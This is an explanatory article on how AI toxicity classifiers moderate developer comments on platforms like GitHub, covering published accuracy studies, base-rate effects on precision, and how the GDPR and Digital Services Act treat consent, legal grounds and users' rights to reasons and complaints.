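# AI content moderation and the law on consent, privacy and user rights

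## How a comment is moderated automatically, and which laws apply

Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a service's own rules, and acting on them. On large services, software does much of the finding. One common tool is the toxicity classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to be rude, insulting, threatening or otherwise abusive. When the score passes a limit the service has chosen, the service acts, and can hide the post or close the account. Data protection law applies because the text comes from someone with an account, so scoring it uses information about a person. A newer body of law on online platforms governs how services treat what their users write.

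Developer platforms such as GitHub, where people host and discuss code, are an awkward case for both automated moderation and the law. Discussion is technical and often blunt, and an account may also serve as its owner's professional record. Maintainers, the often unpaid people who run a software project and decide what goes into it, do much of the moderating.

### One comment, from posting to complaint

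Suppose a contributor comments "kill the child process, this hack is stupid" on a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code with a discussion thread attached. The first half is routine to a programmer, because a child process is a program that another program has started, and "kill" is the usual command for stopping one. The second half is rude about a hack, meaning a quick and inelegant fix.

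How rude the comment is depends on who wrote the hack. *Combating Toxic Language* (Zhuo, Yang and Peng, 2025) reviews research on toxicity in software engineering and adopts a definition from Sarker and colleagues. Sarker and colleagues' labelling rules count an insult to a person's work as toxic but let developers call their own code stupid. If the contributor wrote the hack, a human labeller following those rules would pass the comment, but its eight words do not show who wrote the hack.

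The platform stores the comment and sends the text to a classifier, together with the username, the project and the time. The classifier returns a score of 0.87. The platform has set its threshold, the score above which the system acts, at 0.80. The comment may not be abusive, since classifiers make mistakes, but the system now takes the action its operators configured. It may send the contributor a private reminder about the project's code of conduct, hide the comment or suspend the account.

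Two European Union laws apply during this process. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the Union's main law on personal data, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, sets the duties of online intermediaries.

| Point in the path | What happens in the example | Main European rules |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the text | The platform passes the comment and username to the classifier | GDPR: a legal ground for the use, and information to users about it |
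| Scoring it | The model returns 0.87 | GDPR: scoring is processing of personal data. DSA: the terms of service must describe the tool |
| Storing the score | The platform logs 0.87 against the account | GDPR: limits on purpose and storage time, and the contributor's right to see the data |
| Acting on it | Reminder, hidden comment or suspension | GDPR: limits on decisions that software makes alone. DSA: restrictions must be diligent, objective and proportionate |
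| Telling the user | The platform explains what it did | DSA: a statement of reasons for listed restrictions |
| Hearing a complaint | The contributor objects | DSA: a free complaint system under staff supervision, then an outside dispute body |

Every comment is collected and scored, including those that score 0.05 and stay up. Data protection law therefore covers all comments, while the DSA's rights to be given reasons and to complain arise only for the comments and accounts the platform acts on.

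Whether the platform must formally explain its decision depends on which action the system takes. Article 17 of the DSA requires a statement of reasons when a hosting service restricts the visibility of content, for example by hiding a comment, cuts off payments, or suspends the service or the account. A private reminder restricts nothing, so the platform can send one without a formal statement, even though it has collected and scored the same text.

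The GDPR and the DSA also require platforms to give information at different times. Under the GDPR, a platform has to inform people when it obtains their data, which in practice means before the contributor types anything. Under the DSA, it has to provide a statement of reasons once a restriction takes effect. A platform that explains its classifier only after hiding a comment therefore meets the DSA duty but not the GDPR one. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which give the joint view of the national data protection authorities, draw a similar contrast for notices about advertising.

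### Illegal content and lawful content that breaks the rules

Article 3(t) DSA defines content moderation broadly, as a provider's activities, "whether automated or not", that aim to detect, identify and address illegal content or information that conflicts with the provider's terms and conditions. These include measures that affect whether others can find or open a post, such as demotion, removal, disabling access and demonetisation, and measures that affect whether the author can keep posting, such as suspending or terminating the account. Because the definition includes detection, scoring a comment counts as moderation even if the comment stays up. But the definition covers only providers' activities, so it does not clearly apply to a volunteer maintainer who hides the comment by hand, using a button the platform supplies.

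Article 3(h) defines illegal content as any information that, in itself or in relation to an activity, breaches Union law or a member state's law that complies with Union law. Examples in recital 12 include illegal hate speech, terrorist content, online stalking and the sharing of private images without consent. For the other category, the platform sets its own standard. It may ban swearing, off-topic posts or sarcasm, and a comment that breaks such a ban breaches only a contract.

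Most toxicity is a breach of contract rather than illegal content. Zhuo and colleagues use a definition of toxicity that lists offensive name-calling, insults, threats, personal attacks, flirtation, sexual references and swearing. Threats are often criminal, and an attack on someone's race or religion may amount to illegal hate speech. Swearing at a colleague usually breaks no law. National laws differ somewhat on what is illegal. Germany makes insult a criminal offence, so a vicious personal attack can be illegal content there. The comment "This hack is stupid" is an opinion about code and would be lawful almost anywhere in the European Union.

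Whether a comment is illegal or only breaches the platform's rules determines which parts of the DSA the developer who wrote it and the platform can use. The duty to give reasons, the complaint system and the duty to apply restrictions proportionately cover both categories. Other provisions cover only illegal content. Article 16 requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content, but it creates no such duty for comments that are merely rude. Article 7 lets a provider search for illegal content on its own initiative, in good faith and diligently, without losing its liability protection for that reason alone. It does not mention searches for breaches of the platform's own rules.

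Official guidance also focuses mainly on illegal content. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) says it amended the guidelines to acknowledge that detecting illegal content often requires processing personal data, and added a paragraph on the legal ground for voluntary searches. Those passages are in a chapter on illegal content. A platform that runs a toxicity classifier mostly to catch insults cannot simply apply the same reasoning, because the public interest in removing a death threat is stronger than the interest in removing the word "stupid".

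### Personal data, controllers and processors

Three terms defined in Article 4 GDPR recur throughout this subject. Their definitions are worded the same in every official copy, including *CHAPTER I*, published by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD).

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A username counts as an identifier, so the law still covers a comment posted under a pseudonym if someone can trace it to a person. Many developers post under their real names. The contributor's comment is personal data, and so is the 0.87 score once the platform can link it to the account.

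A controller is whoever decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how personal data are processed, and is responsible for the result. If GitHub chose to run a classifier over public comments and set the threshold, it would be the controller. In its response to the draft guidelines, the digital rights network EDRi (2025) welcomed their recognition that intermediaries become controllers when they process personal data to meet the DSA's moderation requirements.

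A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf. A company that hosts the model would be a processor if it receives the text, returns a score and uses neither for anything else. It is harder to tell who is the controller and who is the processor when a project's maintainers install another party's moderation bot on a platform that neither of them owns.

### What each body of law regulates

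The GDPR regulates almost anything that an organisation does with personal data, from collection to erasure. It binds controllers and processors established in the Union, wherever their servers are. It also binds those established elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor behaviour that takes place there. It therefore covers an American platform that offers free accounts to European users. Each use of personal data needs a legal ground, and consent is only one of several. The law exempts individuals acting in the course of a "purely personal or household activity", but this exemption is hard to apply to moderating a public software project. The GDPR has no general exemption for small organisations. *EU's Digital Services Act Just Became Applicable*, a 2023 analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, contrasts this with the DSA's lighter treatment of small firms.

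The DSA, fully applicable since 17 February 2024, imposes duties on intermediaries according to the type and size of their service. Any intermediary that serves users in the Union must publish its moderation rules, including its use of algorithms. Hosting services, which store what users provide, must also accept reports of illegal content and give reasons for restrictions. Online platforms, which both store content and spread it to the public, must also provide a complaint system. The heaviest duties, such as assessing systemic risks, fall on services that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The 19 services it first designated, in April 2023, included social networks, marketplaces, app stores and search engines, but no developer platforms.

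A developer discussion that anyone can open counts as public because its audience is potentially unlimited. A private repository does not if its owner picks each member by hand, because recital 14 excludes groups where a person decides whom to admit. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from the yearly moderation reports and the complaint system unless they run a very large platform. They must still provide a statement of reasons, so a twelve-person code-hosting company that hides the contributor's comment must explain why. No layer carries a general duty to monitor, and Article 8 forbids authorities to impose one, so a platform that scores every comment usually does so by choice.

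The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the European Union and now amends its own version. That version is still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), although its definitions refer to the Data Protection Act 2018 and to domestic law. The UK and EU versions have begun to differ, notably on automated decisions, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British rules. The British counterpart of the DSA is the Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. It applies to services with links to the United Kingdom on which users can encounter one another's posts, including services based abroad. Its main duties concern illegal content and material harmful to children, and it does not require platforms to remove comments between adults that are rude but lawful.

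The United States has no federal equivalent of either European law. Privacy rights depend largely on state statutes, such as the California Consumer Privacy Act, which bind businesses above certain sizes, and on the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against companies that deceive consumers, for example by breaking their own privacy promises. Federal law on moderation mostly protects the platform. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields services from liability for much of what users post and for removing, in good faith, material they consider objectionable, even if the Constitution protects it. The First Amendment restrains government, so a contributor whose comment is removed from a private platform generally has no free-speech claim against the company. A developer in Ohio whose comment is removed may be entitled only to what the terms of service promise, even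 where a developer in Lyon would be entitled to written reasons.

### How the two European laws apply to the same act

When the platform hides the contributor's comment, the DSA applies because the platform is restricting the visibility of content, and the GDPR applies because it is using personal data. The DSA does not override the GDPR if the two conflict, because Article 2(4)(g) of the DSA makes it "without prejudice" to Union law on personal data. Without that provision, the usual rule for conflicts between laws of the same rank would favour the DSA as the later and more specific law. Recital 10 adds that data protection law alone governs the protection of individuals when others process their data.

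The clause does not say how a platform should satisfy both laws. In 2023 the FPF read it as "seemingly" giving the GDPR precedence over most of the DSA. The EDPB has since said that the two laws have equal rank and that authorities must interpret them compatibly. Under strict GDPR precedence, a DSA duty would give way whenever it was in tension with data protection, whereas equal rank requires the platform to find a way to comply with both.

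*Without Prejudice to What?*, an October 2026 essay by Wünschelbaum, gives the most usable account of how the GDPR works alongside other laws. Wünschelbaum is an adviser at Hamburg's data protection authority but wrote in a personal capacity. On this account, the GDPR remains the framework, but other laws can affect how it applies. They may create a legal obligation that itself justifies a use of data, or indicate which interests deserve weight when the GDPR requires balancing them. They may also narrow the available grounds for using data, as the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms do.

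In the example, sending the statement of reasons and scoring the comment must therefore be assessed separately. The DSA requires the platform to send the statement, so that legal obligation can justify using the contributor's contact details and the record of the decision to do so. No comparable duty requires an ordinary platform to score every comment for rudeness. For scoring, the platform still has to balance the competing interests under the GDPR, and the DSA can at most add weight to one side. EDRi likewise asked the regulators to underline that complying with the DSA does not by itself make processing lawful or proportionate.

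The FPF put the platform rules above the GDPR only on liability, relying on a GDPR clause that preserves the older exemptions for hosts. That reading is now hard to maintain after *Russmedia Digital* (2025). According to Wünschelbaum's summary, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a host's exemption from liability does not remove its responsibilities under the GDPR, and that a service must build in safeguards before sensitive data is published. A developer platform that does not know about a comment revealing a maintainer's illness may therefore be exempt from liability under the DSA but still be responsible under the GDPR for the personal data in it.

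## What counts as toxic among developers, and how often classifiers err

A platform that has to justify scoring every comment, or hiding one, needs to know how often its classifier is right. Researchers who label developers' comments by hand disagree about what counts as toxic, and this partly explains why published accuracy figures differ.

### Two definitions and three test comments

The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a text-scoring service created by Google's Jigsaw unit. The definition covers text that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable". *Did You Miss My Comment or What?* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) uses a fuller version, which adds that the language is likely to make someone leave a discussion, so a labeller has to imagine its effect on a reader.

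In *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020) wrote the seven-part toxicity checklist for developers that Zhuo and colleagues adopted. Its items range from offensive name-calling to swearing, and labellers using it judge a text by its content, regardless of its effect.

Zhuo and colleagues quote a developer who wants to remove an anti-cheat feature and calls it a "pain in the ass". Labellers may well disagree about whether this comment is toxic. Under the checklist it is, because swearing counts whatever its target. Under Perspective's wording a labeller could decide either way, though an insult to a feature seems unlikely to make anyone leave a discussion.

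"Kill the child process" is not toxic under either definition, so software that flags it is wrong. Sarker and colleagues warn that general-purpose tools may wrongly flag comments containing "kill", "junk" and "dump". Large language models can make the same mistake. *ToxiShield* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, given a basic prompt, labelled a suggestion to "kill all the commented-out source" as a threat.

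Suppose a user writes to an unpaid maintainer, "This has been open for two weeks. Please have the fix in Friday's release, as my team depends on it." The comment contains nothing on the checklist, but it could still be "unreasonable". Miller and colleagues would probably call it entitled, their word for demands made as if the user had a contract or had paid. They found that maintainers often treat such demands as toxic and say so.

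The definitions also differ on self-deprecation, which the checklist's labelling rules exempt. Miller and colleagues count slurs that people aim at themselves as unprofessional, one of their kinds of toxicity, because bystanders may find them off-putting. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (Sarker, Turzo and Bosu, 2025) applies the exemption only where the author does not swear, so it would exempt "my stupid code" but not "my shitty code".

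Newer definitions differ. The 2025 study lists eleven categories, including entitlement, arrogance and anger directed at software, so the anti-cheat comment still counts as toxic. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, ask whether the language could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome, and they separate hostility towards people from harsh words about code. The comment would probably not count as toxic under that test.

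If a platform asks users in its terms of service to be respectful but uses a classifier trained on the seven-part checklist, it is enforcing a ban on swearing that is not in those terms.

### What toxicity on GitHub looks like, and how common it is

Toxic discussions are so rare that a random sample would contain hardly any. Miller and colleagues therefore collected candidates by several routes, including an older classifier, mentions of a code of conduct, and discussions that maintainers had locked as "too heated". They read the candidates and chose 100 toxic GitHub issues, which are discussion threads about bugs or requests. Of these, 55 contained insults, 25 entitlement and 21 arrogance, with some overlap. About half contained no swearing. Because the researchers picked the sample, it shows the forms toxicity takes but not how common each form is.

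In a 2025 study, Sarker and colleagues ran ToxiCR, a classifier trained on 19,651 code review comments, over 101.5 million pull request comments from 2,828 projects. It flagged about 756,000 of them, or 0.74%. Two people then read 600 of the flagged comments and judged 532 of them toxic, about 89%. Of those 532, 58% contained swearing, 17% contained insults and 3% expressed entitlement.

The drop in entitlement from 25% to 3% probably reflects the method more than a difference between issues and pull requests. Nearly half of ToxiCR's training data was profanity, according to Anindya and colleagues, so it is good at finding profanity. Checking flagged comments by hand also cannot reveal the toxic comments ToxiCR missed. To measure those misses, the 2025 study tested ToxiCR on a separate set of sentences from locked GitHub issues, where it found 87% of the toxic ones. But maintainers lock the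 most heated discussions, so this result is weak evidence of how well ToxiCR finds quiet condescension in an ordinary review.

Rahman and colleagues offer the best recent estimate of how common toxicity is. They gathered 124,757 English-language discussions from 340 popular projects, each started between January 2024 and January 2025 and with at least one reply. A small language model, Ministral, labelled each discussion. Two researchers then read 1,874 discussions whose labels a second model had flagged as doubtful, and changed 169 labels, 155 of them from acceptable to toxic. After these corrections, 946 discussions, or 0.76%, were labelled toxic.

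The researchers also checked 5,000 discussions that the second model had not picked out and found 11 errors. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 129 more errors, most of them toxic discussions labelled acceptable. The true share of toxic discussions may therefore be slightly above 0.8%.

Raman and colleagues had earlier estimated the rate at 6 in 1,000 for 2012 to 2018, which Miller and colleagues thought was probably too high. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the 0.74% refers to single comments and counts swearing at code, while the 0.76% refers to whole discussions and uses a definition that counts less technical criticism as toxic. All of the estimates are below 1%, which makes toxicity rare enough to cause problems for a classifier.

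### Precision and recall

The two most important measures are precision, the share of a classifier's flags that are right, and recall, the share of toxic texts that it flags. Platforms publish error rates in the reports the DSA requires, but academic studies describe their test material in far more detail.

In 2020, Sarker and colleagues tested five toxicity detectors, four of them general-purpose, on 6,533 code review comments and 4,140 chat messages from developers, and judged none good enough for practical use. Retraining two of the detectors on developer text improved them a lot. That work led to ToxiCR, and ToxiShield followed in 2026.

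ToxiShield is a browser extension that checks a review comment while its author is still writing. If its filter scores the draft as toxic, a second model classifies the kind of toxicity and explains the problem, and a third suggests a politer wording that the author can accept. The filter is a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, which Anindya and colleagues trained on 38,761 labelled comments.

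| Classifier | Tested on | Toxic share of test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiCR, published figures | Code review comments | about 19% | 91% | 87% |
| ToxiCR, tested by Anindya and colleagues | Pull request comments | 26% | 74% | 87% |
| ToxiShield filter, same test | Pull request comments | 26% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, same test | Pull request comments | 26% | 96% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, tested by Rahman and colleagues | GitHub discussions | 22% | 100% | 50% |
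| Ministral alone, against their final labels | GitHub discussions | 0.8% | 98% | 84% |
| ToxiShield filter, retrained and tested by them | GitHub discussions | 4% | about 9% | about 35% |

The last two rows are calculations from published counts and scores. Ministral's row makes it look better than it is, because people reread only a small part of its output.

ToxiShield's two results differ widely. In the original test, the filter made 59 mistakes on 3,877 comments, but the researchers had made the test easier than real use. A labeller confirmed 30,000 random comments as acceptable, and the researchers then removed the 1,359 that contained explicit profanity. Those are the comments most likely to fool a classifier, and a real platform would still include them.

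The retest was also demanding because ToxiShield's filter was trained on single comments, while Rahman and colleagues applied it to whole discussions and used a different definition of toxicity. They found that it often reacted to an isolated expression of frustration and ignored the surrounding conversation. A platform that used the filter on its issue threads would face much the same conditions, so the 98% does not show what its users would experience.

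Large language models often err in the other direction. In the tests above, GPT-4o and Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, produced few or no false positives but missed about half of the toxic material. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is long out of date, so current models may do better. Researchers have tried large language models on this task since at least 2023, when *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* tested ChatGPT on issue comments without training it for the task.

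Classifiers tend to miss hostility without rude words. Ehsani, Rezapour and Chatterjee (2024), in *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications*, give the example of telling a user that a plugin already exists and that they have nobody to blame but themselves. Their own classifiers, which added measures of moral and emotional language, reached F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 67.5% on code reviews and 64.8% on issue comments.

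Language models are not always so cautious. Imran and Sarker (2025), in *Silent Is Not Actually Silent*, ran ToxiCR and Meta's Llama 3.1 over 8,723 bug-report threads and read 203 of those that scored highly. Only 81 were toxic. ToxiCR had flagged 186 of the 203, 80 of them correctly, and Llama had flagged 165, 59 of them correctly. Some false alarms came from stack traces, the technical printouts users paste in when a program crashes. File names ending in ".ass" and a font called "nerd-font" could also trigger a detector.

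A thread is also easier to flag wrongly than a comment, because a single misclassified comment is enough to get the whole thread flagged. The threads in that study averaged more than ten comments.

### Why rare toxicity means many wrong flags

In most of the tests in the table, at least a fifth of the texts were toxic. The share is far lower on a real platform, and precision falls as the share falls.

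If 6 in 1,000 discussions are toxic, then 600 out of 100,000 are. A classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, both invented for this example, would flag 540 of them. It would also flag 2% of the 99,400 acceptable discussions, or 1,988, so about 21% of its 2,528 flags would be right.

If 5% of discussions are toxic, the same classifier flags 4,500 toxic discussions and 1,900 acceptable ones, so about 70% of its flags are right. In general, precision equals rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of texts that are toxic, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. When p is tiny, even a small f greatly lowers precision.

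Something close to this has happened in practice. Miller and colleagues read 494 issues that an earlier detector had flagged, and 82 were toxic, or 17%. (They report the other 83% as a "false positive rate", but it is the share of flags that were wrong, a different quantity from the 2% above.)

The 2025 study of 2,828 projects shows that precision can stay high even when toxicity is rare. If 11% of ToxiCR's 756,000 flags were wrong, it wrongly flagged about 85,000 of some 100 million acceptable comments, or fewer than 1 in 1,000. But the study counts swearing as toxic, and swearing is easy to detect. Developers on a project that tolerates swearing would agree with far fewer of the flags.

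### What moving the threshold changes

A platform that raises its threshold will usually make fewer wrong flags but miss more toxic comments. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) published results at four thresholds for forecasting whether GitHub discussions would turn toxic. They showed a language model the part of each discussion that came before the first toxic comment, had it summarise how the participants were treating one another, and asked for the probability that toxicity would follow. The test used 159 discussions that turned toxic and 207 that did not.

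The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5, the better of the two models tested, at its best setting. The first two results columns show counts calculated from the published precision and recall. The last column applies the same error rates to a platform where 6 in 1,000 discussions turn toxic.

| Threshold | Toxic discussions flagged (of 159) | Acceptable discussions flagged (of 207) | Precision in the test | Precision at 6 in 1,000 |
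|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 159 | 200 | 44% | under 1% |
| 0.3 | 137 | 8 | 94% | about 12% |
| 0.5 | 76 | 1 | 99% | about 37% |
| 0.7 | 52 | 1 | 98% | about 29% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the model flags nearly everything. Raising the threshold to 0.3 removes almost all the false alarms, but the model misses 22 more toxic discussions. Raising it to 0.5 makes the model miss another 61 while removing only seven more false alarms, but this still triples precision on a real platform. The last two figures in the final column are rough because each is based on a single false alarm.

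The contributor's comment in the running example scored 0.87, but this does not mean it has an 87% chance of being toxic. A classifier trained on data in which a quarter of the comments were toxic will tend to give scores that are too high when fewer than 1 in 100 of the comments it scores are toxic.

Asking a language model how sure it is may not help either. Rahman and colleagues had Ministral rate its confidence in each label from 0 to 10. With the best cut-off they found for sending labels to a human, these ratings caught only 14% of its mistakes. Their second model, which used Ministral's ratings of features such as escalation and subtle criticism, caught 69%. A platform that wants people to review doubtful cases therefore needs a way to find them other than the classifier's own confidence.

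### Who bears the errors

The accuracy figures above average over all writers and are not broken down by dialect or first language, so they cannot show whether a developer in São Paulo is wrongly flagged more often than one in Seattle.

The tests in the developer studies largely leave out people who write in languages other than English. Zhuo and colleagues found that datasets of toxic developer text are overwhelmingly in English. Rahman and colleagues and Imran and Sarker collected only English discussions. The description of ToxiShield's filter on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists English as its only language. The tests therefore don't show how the classifiers would treat a comment in Portuguese.

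Developer text offers only indirect evidence on whether classifiers err more often with people who write in English as a second language. Imran and colleagues looked for what first derailed each of their 159 toxic discussions. In 27 cases it was a breakdown in communication, a category that includes misunderstandings, typos and language barriers that made a comment seem hostile. If readers mistake clumsy phrasing for hostility, the people who label training data may do the same. A classifier would then learn the mistake and could plausibly err more often with these writers, though the 27 cases don't measure whether this happens.

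Most direct evidence of classifier bias comes from general online text. Studies published in 2019 found that classifiers were more likely to mark Twitter posts as offensive if they were written in African American English. Sarker and colleagues cite research showing that raters' prejudices had made classifiers biased against groups including gay, Black and Muslim people. Ehsani and colleagues cite later work linking toxicity ratings to the raters' identities and beliefs. Similar bias could well occur on GitHub, but none of this work measured it there.

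What counts as toxic in developer text differs most clearly between communities. In a 2025 study by Sarker and colleagues, game projects were about seven times as likely as others to fall into the most toxic group. The researchers then left game projects out of part of the analysis because people in many of them do not find swearing offensive. A single threshold for a whole platform would flag many comments in those projects that nobody there minded.

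### Why a suspension needs a lower error rate than a reminder

If the platform in the earlier calculation sends a private reminder for each of its 2,528 flags, it bothers 1,988 people who did nothing wrong, and most of them lose a few seconds. If it suspends accounts instead, the same error rate means that up to 1,988 people lose access to their projects, perhaps in the middle of a release or a job application.

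The precision a platform needs depends on the action it takes. At 21% precision, there are almost four wrong actions for every right one. Reminders still do more good than harm at that level if the harm from a wrong one is less than about a quarter of the benefit from a right one. If a wrongful suspension does ten times as much harm as a justified one does good, the platform needs precision above 91%. These weights are assumptions that people will disagree about, but any sensible choice would give the two actions different thresholds.

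Imran and colleagues suggest that a forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 could trigger an automatic reminder to stay civil. Above 0.7, the software could alert a moderator but would take no other action itself.

ToxiShield is milder still, because it acts before anyone else has seen the comment, but its advice can be wrong too. Anindya, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews*, describe a reviewer who objected to a variable name because it implied that an item was disgusted by the person picking it up. The rewriting model treated the comment as toxic because the reviewer's suggested replacement contained the word "disgusting". The commenter can ignore such advice while drafting, but if the platform had hidden the comment, the project would have lost a useful correction.

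Platforms sometimes try to avoid wrongful suspensions by waiting for several flags. That works only if the classifier's errors are independent, and often they are not. A developer who maintains subtitle software will mention ".ass" files every week, since that is the extension of a common subtitle format. A classifier that misreads it once will misread it again, so three flags on that account would repeat the same mistake.

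Having a person read the flags is a better safeguard, and toxicity is rare enough to make this practical. The two researchers who checked 1,874 doubtful discussions for Rahman and colleagues needed about 16 hours, or roughly half a minute each. At that pace, checking all 2,528 flags in the example would take about 22 hours. Half a minute may be too short for a decision about someone's account, but even at five minutes each, checking the flags from 100,000 discussions would take about 210 hours.

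## Consent and the other legal grounds for scanning public comments

A platform needs a legal ground before its classifier scores any comment, even one that anyone can read. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six such grounds. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) apply the GDPR to personal data that companies collect from public websites.

Under the GDPR, most platforms that scan public comments will have to rely on their legitimate interests as the legal ground, which means weighing their reasons for scanning against the interests of the people whose data they use. Accepting terms of service is almost never consent, though people often assume it is, and even valid consent would be of little use against abuse.

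### What counts as consent

Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. To get consent for a toxicity classifier, a platform would have to tell a developer that software scores comments and why. The developer would then have to actively agree to that specific use, with a real option to refuse.

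Article 7 adds several conditions. The platform must be able to prove that the developer consented. If it asks for consent in a document that also covers other matters, it must set the request clearly apart. The developer can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Anyone judging whether the consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether the platform made its service conditional on consent to a use of data that the service does not need.

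Accepting terms of service creates a contract in which the developer promises, among other things, not to harass anyone, and the platform promises to host the developer's code. One click can bind someone to fifty contract clauses, but consent has to be specific to a use of data.

The GDPR requires platforms to tell users about the scoring of their comments, whichever legal ground the platforms rely on. A line above the comment box saying that software checks for abuse helps to meet that duty, but it does not establish consent, because the platform has not asked users to agree to anything.

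Under Recital 32 of the GDPR, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent. The Court of Justice confirmed in its 2019 *Planet49* judgment that a box the user has to untick is not valid consent. A developer who receives an email about a new classifier and keeps commenting has therefore not consented. People have a right to object to some uses of their data, but failing to object does not count as consent.

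### Why accepting the terms does not make scanning lawful

The usual argument for consent has four steps:

1. The terms of service disclose that software checks comments for abuse.
2. The user accepted the terms.
3. Accepting the terms is consent to the uses of data they disclose.
4. The scanning is therefore lawful.

DOT Europe (2025), an association of internet companies, similarly wrote in its reply to the EDPB's draft guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR that most moderation decisions enforce terms "which the user has consented to by using the service". Using a service is not consent under the GDPR, but DOT Europe was discussing how seriously those decisions affect users and may have meant consent in the everyday sense.

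Platforms usually do disclose their moderation tools, because the DSA requires them to describe these tools in their terms. Account holders have usually accepted those terms, but their acceptance does not amount to consent.

One problem is that the clause about scanning is bundled with clauses on copyright, payment and liability, and users accept them all with a single click. Article 7(2) requires a separate request for consent. Under recital 43, consent is presumed not to be freely given if people cannot agree to some uses of their data and refuse others where separate choices would be appropriate.

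A bigger problem arises if the platform refuses an account to anyone who will not agree to scoring, because Article 7(4) then counts heavily against the consent. Such a condition is not absolutely banned, but in *Meta Platforms* (2023) the Court of Justice held that users must be able to refuse uses of data that the contract does not need without giving up the service entirely. The platform may offer them an equivalent alternative, for an appropriate fee if necessary. A developer whose employer depends on a project hosted on GitHub cannot easily go elsewhere. If the platform argues that it could not run the service without scoring, that argument supports relying on the contract as its legal ground instead of consent.

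Finally, the terms let users withdraw from scoring only by closing their accounts. Someone who agreed with one click must be able to withdraw about as easily, without losing the account.

A platform could fix these problems with a separate, unticked box and a switch in the settings. Valid consent would still only supply the legal ground. The platform would also have to limit the data it uses, keep it accurate and follow the GDPR's other principles, so the conclusion that scanning is "therefore lawful" goes too far.

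### Why valid consent would not stop abuse

Suppose a platform adds a box for agreeing to have comments scored and a switch for turning scoring off, and accounts work the same whether or not their owners agree. A user ticks the box, sends a maintainer several threats, receives a warning and turns scoring off. The earlier scoring remains lawful under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, but the platform can no longer rely on consent to score that user's comments.

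The platform cannot close a user's account for withdrawing consent. Under Recital 42 of the GDPR, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment. If the platform keeps scoring the user's comments on another legal ground, the choice to withdraw was never real. The platform can still act on threats that someone reports, but by then the maintainer may have read them. Voluntary scoring would probably cover mostly people who had no intention of abusing anyone.

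Consent also doesn't work as a legal ground when a comment mentions someone other than its author. Suppose a contributor writes, "Lena wrote this garbage when she was off sick." Lena left the project years ago and has no account. The comment contains personal data about Lena as well as its author, and the author cannot consent for her. To rely on consent, the platform would have to find Lena and ask her permission before checking whether the comment insults her.

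The comment also mentions Lena's health, and Article 9 GDPR protects health data more strictly. The platform may therefore need a justification beyond its ordinary legal ground.

### Contract, legal obligation and the other grounds

The GDPR does not rank its six legal grounds, so a platform does not have to try consent first. The table compares all six for one use of data, scoring every public comment for rudeness.

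| Ground in Article 6(1) GDPR | When it applies | Scoring every public comment for rudeness |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person freely agrees to the specific use | Fails for anyone who refuses or withdraws, and for people like Lena |
| Contract | The use is necessary to perform a contract with that person | Doubtful, because the platform can host comments without scoring them |
| Legal obligation | European Union or national law requires the use | Generally unavailable, because no general duty to scan exists |
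| Vital interests | The use is necessary to protect someone's life | Covers emergencies, such as a suicide threat, but not routine scoring |
| Public task | The law gives the controller a public task or official authority | Private platforms rarely have one |
| Legitimate interests | The use is necessary for a legitimate aim, and the person's interests do not override it | The most likely ground, if the platform passes the three-step test |

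Google's *Response to the EDPB on the draft Guidelines 03/2025* (2025) argued for the contract ground, saying that moderation can be necessary to enforce terms the user has agreed to, and asked the EDPB to recognise this. Google has a point that a promise to keep discussions civil is worth little if nobody enforces it.

But the Court of Justice reads "necessary" strictly. In *Meta Platforms* it held that using the data must be objectively indispensable for a purpose integral to what the contract provides for the user. Scoring a contributor's comment mainly benefits other people. The platform's promises to them cannot easily justify using the contributor's data, because this ground requires a contract with the person whose data the platform uses.

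*Personal Data Processing by Online Platforms and Search Engines* (Soares Farinho, 2024) argues that platforms need very little personal data to perform their contracts. Like Lena, people who visit a platform without registering have no contract with it, and the work points out that platforms collect data about these visitors too.

Legal obligation suits some of the work around a moderation decision better. Soares Farinho listed several DSA duties that can provide this ground, including obeying official orders to act against illegal content, handling reports of it, giving users reasons and notifying authorities of certain suspected crimes. None of these duties requires a platform to score every comment. The duty to notify authorities applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, and does not require the service to search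 for such information.

Some laws require more active detection. In its 2025 draft, the EDPB gave the example of services that make large amounts of copyright-protected work available to the public for profit. The 2019 Copyright Directive requires these services to make best efforts to keep out specific works that rights-holders have identified. This duty does not apply to GitHub's core service, because the directive excludes platforms for developing and sharing open source software. The duty also concerns copying, so it could not justify scoring comments for rudeness.

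### The legitimate interests test, step by step

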